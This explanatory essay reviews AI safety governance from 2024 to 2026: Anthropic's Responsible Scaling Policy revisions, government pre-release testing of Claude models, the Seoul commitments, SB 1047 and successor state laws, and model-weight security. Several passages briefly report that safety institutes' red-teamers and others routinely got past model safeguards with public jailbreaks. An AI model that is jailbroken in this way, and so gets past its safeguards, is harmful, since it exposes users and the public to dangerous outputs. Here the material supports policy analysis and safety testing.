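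The loophole also depends on comparing each model with the one just before it. If models were compared with the last one to have had the full tests, the large model would trigger the rule unless the small one had been through them too. And the example is more relevant to whatever large model came after Claude 3.5 Sonnet than to Sonnet itself. It does not explain how Sonnet improved so much at coding on less than a fourfold increase, so it does not answer the first objection.

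### What became of the rules

Anthropic (2026) admits several lapses in the RSP's first year in the October 2024 entry of its public record of changes to the policy. The most recent tests had finished three days late. Some had left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step. In one area, Anthropic had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer. The company judged that these lapses had posed at most minimal risk to the safety of its models.

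The version of the RSP adopted that month kept the fourfold threshold and lengthened the three-month interval to six months. It dropped the fixed buffer because the science of testing could not support such a precise number. It also added a threshold for models that can significantly speed up AI research, and removed a 2023 promise to plan the company's finances so that it could afford a pause in training. Critics noticed that the list of changes did not mention this removal.

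The larger break came with version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic (2026) announced on 24 February 2026. The earlier policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. Anthropic dropped that commitment but did not weaken any safeguard already in use, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance research center.

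Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in force since July, gives the reason. If one developer paused while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic now promises to delay in only two situations, both involving models that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research. The first is when it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has convincing safeguards, and its own are not yet as good.

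Anthropic can now also argue that a model adds little to the risk that other companies' models already create. If that argument plays a major role in a decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve the risk report behind it. The RSP in force in June 2024 ruled out this kind of reasoning.

Anthropic has also dropped the fourfold threshold. It now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than those it has already analyzed. Whether a model meets that standard is a matter of judgment, which addresses the complaint about coding scores but leaves outsiders without a number to check.

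Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, a mid-sized model, describes lighter testing under these rules. Because more capable Claude models already existed, Anthropic used only automated tests for biological risks and skipped the slower studies with human participants. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could not have qualified for lighter testing for that reason, since it was better than every earlier Claude.

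The rewrite of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) revived the argument of 2024, this time over a written policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) defended the changes, which he had led. He said that Anthropic had always been able to revise the RSP, and that the text had warned it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. But he conceded that people had easily come to think Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause alone, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the post replied that employees had never described the policy as conditional on what other companies did, and that making it so was a massive change. Mowshowitz, who had found no broken hard commitment in 2024, reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments.

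Critics had meanwhile returned to Amodei's 2022 conversations. In a long critique in late 2025, Samin reported that a third person, the early investor Nishad Singh, had come away with the same impression as Moskovitz. Another writer listed possible explanations, including that listeners heard more than Amodei meant, that he was deliberately ambiguous, and that he deceived them. The writer thought even an honest misunderstanding was serious when the speaker was raising large sums to build a dangerous technology. A third account makes a simple misunderstanding less likely, but it doesn't show whether Amodei changed his mind or gave an assurance he never meant to keep.

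### Holding models back again

By 2026 Anthropic was openly building models at the frontier and again withholding some of them. It limited access to Claude Mythos Preview because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that a general release could have helped attackers. Anthropic was worried about what users could do with the model, whereas in 2022 it had worried about showing others what was possible. The later concern is much closer to the reasoning of the RSP than to the policy Branwen described.

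In November 2026, Anthropic reported reaching one of the RSP's most serious thresholds, a doubling of the pace of AI progress that plausibly comes from AI doing the research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's statement to investors, which based the finding on "what we expect from future models" and on the company's overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, though the company was uncertain about this.

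On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The RSP leaves the company free to pause whenever it sees fit, without having to show that it is ahead of its rivals or that they have good safeguards. It can also end the pause on its own judgment. In the essay announcing the pause, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the danger from AI depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong, and proposes principles for legislation.

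## AI policy in the same week, and what came of it

Anthropic showed Claude 3.5 Sonnet to a government before releasing it, though no law required this. Much of the policy debate that Mowshowitz covered in *AI #70* was about how far to rely on such voluntary steps. The previous month, AI companies had made safety promises at a summit in Seoul. A California bill, SB 1047, would have turned similar promises into law.

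### Government testing before release

The plan for government testing dates from Britain's summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said his new AI Safety Institute would be ready to assess the next generation of models before companies deployed them in 2024. UKTN (2023) noted that it was unclear whether the agreement was voluntary or binding.

In spring 2024 Politico reported, citing four people close to the matter, that OpenAI and Meta were about to release new models without giving the institute access. Anthropic had not yet let the institute test a model before release either. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, said companies could not jump through hoops in every jurisdiction. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called pre-release testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

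Some people concluded that the companies had broken a promise. Others found only a summit document in which no company clearly promised to hand over future models, though people at the institute had apparently believed there was such a commitment. A reader of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter commented that the article had several inaccuracies.

The institute's own statements suggest that access was scarce. In the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (May 2024), its chair, Ian Hogarth, mentioned only one frontier model that the institute had tested before deployment. A month later, Hersey (2024), in *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute*, called Anthropic's decision "a rare move" and reported that the institute had so far received models only from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The charge of a broken promise is weaker, because nobody produced a record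 of the promise.

The British institute shared its results on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the US AI Safety Institute under an agreement the two governments had signed in April. One critic thought the testers had probably received only shallow access, because Anthropic described its techniques for getting answers without refusals as internal, and the critic assumed the company would have mentioned giving outsiders anything similar. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off. Testers who keep running into refusals may miss a dangerous ability that users, with far more time, later find.

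This was an inference from Anthropic's silence, and the institute had another way to get past refusals. In tests that April, it had found public models' safeguards vulnerable to even basic jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's restrictions. Mowshowitz thought the institute's work looked reasonable but was hard to evaluate from outside.

### The joint test of October 2024

Much more of the next test was made public. Before the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet was released in October 2024, the American and British institutes jointly tested it and gave Anthropic their findings. They compared it with the June version, GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1-preview. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* includes these results.

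| Test | Institute | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public cybersecurity challenges | US | 32.5% | 35% |
| Cybersecurity tasks at "apprentice" level | UK | 36% | 29% |
| Improving a machine-learning model (100% = the best humans have done) | US | 57% | 48% |
| Software engineering tasks | UK | 66% | 64% |
| General reasoning tasks | UK | 47% | 35% |

The upgraded model solved 13 of the 40 public challenges, and the best comparison model solved 14. The institutes warned that the smaller differences might fall within the margin of error.

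In biology, the American testers found that the model performed about as well as the others and, on most question sets, well below human experts. When they gave it bioinformatics software, it sometimes beat the experts. Testing a model without tools can therefore understate what a user with the right tools could do.

Both institutes also tried to break the model's safeguards. Public jailbreaks got past them in most of the American tests, and the British testers could routinely get past them too. The institutes described all their findings as preliminary because they had limited time and resources.

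### Government testing in 2026

Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026, the institute was the only government organization outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). It released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

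The American institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, in addition to its existing partnerships. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that developers often supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed, which is the kind of access the critic had found missing in June 2024.

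On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), officials develop classified tests of hacking ability, and the National Security Agency's director decides which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorize any licensing requirement.

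Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them until 1 July. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision "entirely arbitrary". The decision apparently followed a jailbreak report from Amazon, without a formal test or agreed threshold. On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. In July, according to Axios, the administration cleared the model for a broad launch.

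Adam Conner, of the Center for American Progress, argues in the think tank's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together amount to licensing. No single step would be enough, in his view, but OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. He accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects that the president can restrict a model in secret and without clear rules. He wants Congress to provide for disclosure and court review.

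Conner's description seems right in substance, because a request is hard to refuse when it comes from a government that has just taken a rival's product off the market. However, OpenAI did agree to the limited launch, and nobody has shown that it acted out of fear.

The administration finalized the framework in August but had still not published it in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). In November it declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, Britain could lose the early access to American models that it had with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

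### The Seoul commitments

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies including Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu signed commitments on frontier models. They promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it and, as appropriate, before and during training. Each company would set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, and explain how it had chosen them. If a company could not keep the risks below its thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model. The companies also promised to be open about how they carried this out, except for details that were dangerous to reveal or commercially sensitive.

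Mowshowitz called the text "remarkably similar" to SB 1047. He said the only substantial parts missing were a procedure for shutting a model down and protection of the model weights. He was not quite right about the weights, since the commitments mention security controls for unreleased weights as an example of how to reduce risk. He also quoted Dan Hendrycks, the head of the Center for AI Safety, who found it revealing that so many people opposed a law that would make companies keep some of these promises.

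The main difference was that at Seoul the companies set their own thresholds, which Mowshowitz thought was worse for everyone, including the companies. He argued that a company that meets a government standard knows it has complied, but one that meets its own standard can still face an arbitrary judgment later. The governance researcher Markus Anderljung was more positive, because most of the companies had no such framework yet, and once they published one, others could point out where it was not sensible.

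Mowshowitz was disappointed by the summit's scientific report, which 30 countries helped prepare. He estimated that more than 95% of it dealt with familiar concerns such as job losses, deepfakes and privacy. The report noted that experts disagreed about loss of control over AI, and he thought it treated their uncertainty as a reason to focus on other things.

Anthropic cited the Seoul commitments, among others, as a reason for testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet voluntarily. Its decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause is harder to reconcile with them, because the Seoul text contains no exception for a company whose rivals do not pause. But each company defines which risks are intolerable, so Anthropic could argue that it has stayed within the commitments, and no outside body is responsible for deciding whether it has.

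### SB 1047

SB 1047 would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm and give reasonable assurance that their models were safe. It would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, at a cost of more than $100 million.

To show how modest SB 1047 was, Mowshowitz compared it with a proposal that the think tank ICFG had made before the Seoul summit. ICFG wanted strict regulation from 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the Californian figure, and a ban on releasing the weights of models above that threshold. It also wanted the threshold to fall over time, because better methods and hardware let developers do more with the same computation. SB 1047's cost threshold worked in the opposite direction, because as computing gets cheaper, $100 million buys more of it and a model has to be larger before the law applies.

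Y Combinator, which funds startups, accepted in a letter that the bill's authors had acted in good faith, but it listed four concerns and proposed dropping the bill and encouraging open-source software instead. Mowshowitz thought all four concerns misstated the bill's practical effects in alarmist terms. He complained that opponents had even demanded, and won, the removal of an exemption that could only have lightened the burden on developers.

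Dean Ball objected that the bill would create a regulatory agency. He drew on public choice theory, which studies how officials and interest groups pursue their own interests through government. Mowshowitz replied that the same argument would count against an agency for any technology with broad benefits.

That description of Ball's argument is fair, but a general argument can still be correct. The events of June 2026 support his suspicion of government power over AI. They also show a limit to his remedy, because the Commerce Department acted under existing export law, without a new agency. Ball was still arguing for a lighter approach in May 2026. According to the James Madison Institute, he and Kevin Frazier proposed that companies voluntarily share models with CAISI a few weeks before release if the models have materially new abilities.

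A poll found 77% in favor of the bill and 13% against, with strong support in both parties. Mowshowitz noted that the question was not neutrally worded, though he considered its claims accurate. The poll is therefore good evidence that people liked the description they heard, but weaker evidence of how they would have voted after hearing both sides.

### Would the bill have covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet?

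The bill would have covered only models that exceeded both the computation threshold and the $100 million training cost threshold. If Amodei is right that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, the bill would not have covered it, however much computation it used.

His figure also allows a rough guess at the computation. The bill's two thresholds coincide when computing costs $100 million / 10^26 FLOP, or $1 per 10^18 FLOP. Suppose that this was the price Anthropic paid and that "a few tens of millions" means $30 million:

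30,000,000 × 10^18 FLOP = 3 × 10^25 FLOP

This is less than a third of SB 1047's compute threshold but three times ICFG's, so only ICFG's proposal would have covered the model. The price of compute is an assumption. At 30 cents per 10^18 FLOP, the same $30 million would have bought the full 10^26 FLOP, but the bill still would not have covered the model because it cost less than $100 million. At 50 cents, a model would have needed 2 × 10^26 FLOP to reach $100 million, so falling prices would have increased the compute needed for the bill to apply.

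SB 1047 would therefore have exempted the model that Mowshowitz considered the best in the world. Supporters could answer that the bill was meant to do this, since it targeted catastrophic harm and the model had stayed below all of Anthropic's warning scores. But the example also shows that computation is only a loose guide to ability. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* describes a compute threshold as "a screen, not a definition of risk". Better methods make such a threshold less reliable, and further training after the main run can change what a model can do with little extra computation. The article recommends combining any threshold with tests for dangerous abilities and a power to update the criteria.

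### The veto and the later state laws

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might be just as dangerous.

California, New York and Illinois have since passed narrower laws. The table is based on two 2026 articles, *New York RAISE Act* by The Paypers and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

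| Law | In force | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report incidents within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 |

New York's duties apply to large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, whereas SB 1047 set its threshold by the cost of the model. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. Many of these duties match what companies had promised at Seoul, where they agreed to write safety frameworks and be open about them. The Illinois audits go further, because the Seoul commitments only required companies to explain whether and how outsiders were involved.

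Congress may still override some state rules. In June 2026 the law firm Pillsbury described a bipartisan draft that would set up a federal framework and temporarily block certain state AI laws.

### Krier's case for watching first

Mowshowitz quoted at length from Séb Krier, a skeptic of early regulation who worked on policy at Google DeepMind, because he thought Krier's argument was good. Krier argued that governments should first observe and monitor AI, then help to set standards and norms, and only then write laws if they are needed. He thought some advocates had reversed this order. A law written too early, he argued, has to precisely define things that are still changing, such as how to test a model, and governments often make poor decisions when they hurry.

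Krier expected AI to need some regulation, and he thought rules focused on cybersecurity made more sense than a single sweeping law. He would rather have seen 50 organizations developing tests and five calling for regulation, but he saw the reverse in 2024. He argued that expecting very powerful AI soon did not justify just any law, and he had no doubt that governments would take notice if such systems really were close.

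Mowshowitz agreed that laws are hard to reverse and that waiting brings better information. He thought how long to wait depended on how much time was left, how quickly governments could move, whether they would act sensibly in a crisis, and whether by then it would be too late. But he argued that because SB 1047 and President Biden's executive order on AI were mainly about transparency and monitoring, anyone who wanted to observe first should have been suggesting improvements to them. He directed this complaint at critics who rejected the bill outright, not at Krier.

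His description fits the bill's reporting duties better than its reasonable assurance requirement, which would have obliged developers to act as well as report. Krier's worry about locking in standards too early still applied to that requirement.

Krier's forecast has held up well. The American government acted within about two months of the Mythos announcement, over cybersecurity concerns. But it restricted Anthropic's models without a published standard, the kind of hurried decision he had warned about. By waiting, officials had gained more information about AI, and CAISI had gained experience from more than 40 evaluations, but the country still had no settled rules for using either.

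### NIST, model weights and music

In June 2024, a House spending bill proposed cutting $100 million from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which housed the US AI Safety Institute. Mowshowitz called this one of the worst possible things to cut, since NIST was already badly underfunded. Even someone who shared Krier's view had reason to object, because NIST was doing the observing. In 2026 NIST still housed the government's testing center for AI models, renamed CAISI.

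Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, so testing and release rules help little after a theft. The RAND report proposed five security levels, each meant to withstand a stronger class of attacker, from amateurs at level 1 to the top-priority operations of the most capable states at level 5.

Mowshowitz thought even level 1 would be hard for a startup to meet. Level 2 means following standard industry practice everywhere, which few companies manage. Level 3 adds serious protection against insiders, level 4 is expensive enough to slow a company's work, and level 5 costs much more. Some of the experts RAND consulted thought level 3 would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. Mowshowitz found the first view highly implausible.

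They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted to reduce the number to the low tens, while others considered that unnecessary or unworkable. Mowshowitz thought the low tens was still far too many, because a plan can't rely on dozens of people all staying uncompromised.

He wrote that everyone agreed a top-level attack on any leading AI company would almost certainly succeed. He could accept that in 2024, when the models were not yet worth such an effort, but he wanted companies to begin preparing. The 2026 executive order extends this concern to the government's own copies by making its access to covered models subject to cybersecurity and insider-threat protections.

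That week the three major record labels also sued the AI music companies Suno and Udio for training on their recordings, seeking up to $150,000 per song. Mowshowitz welcomed a test of the law and predicted that Congress would quickly change it if the courts allowed companies to produce soundalikes without paying.
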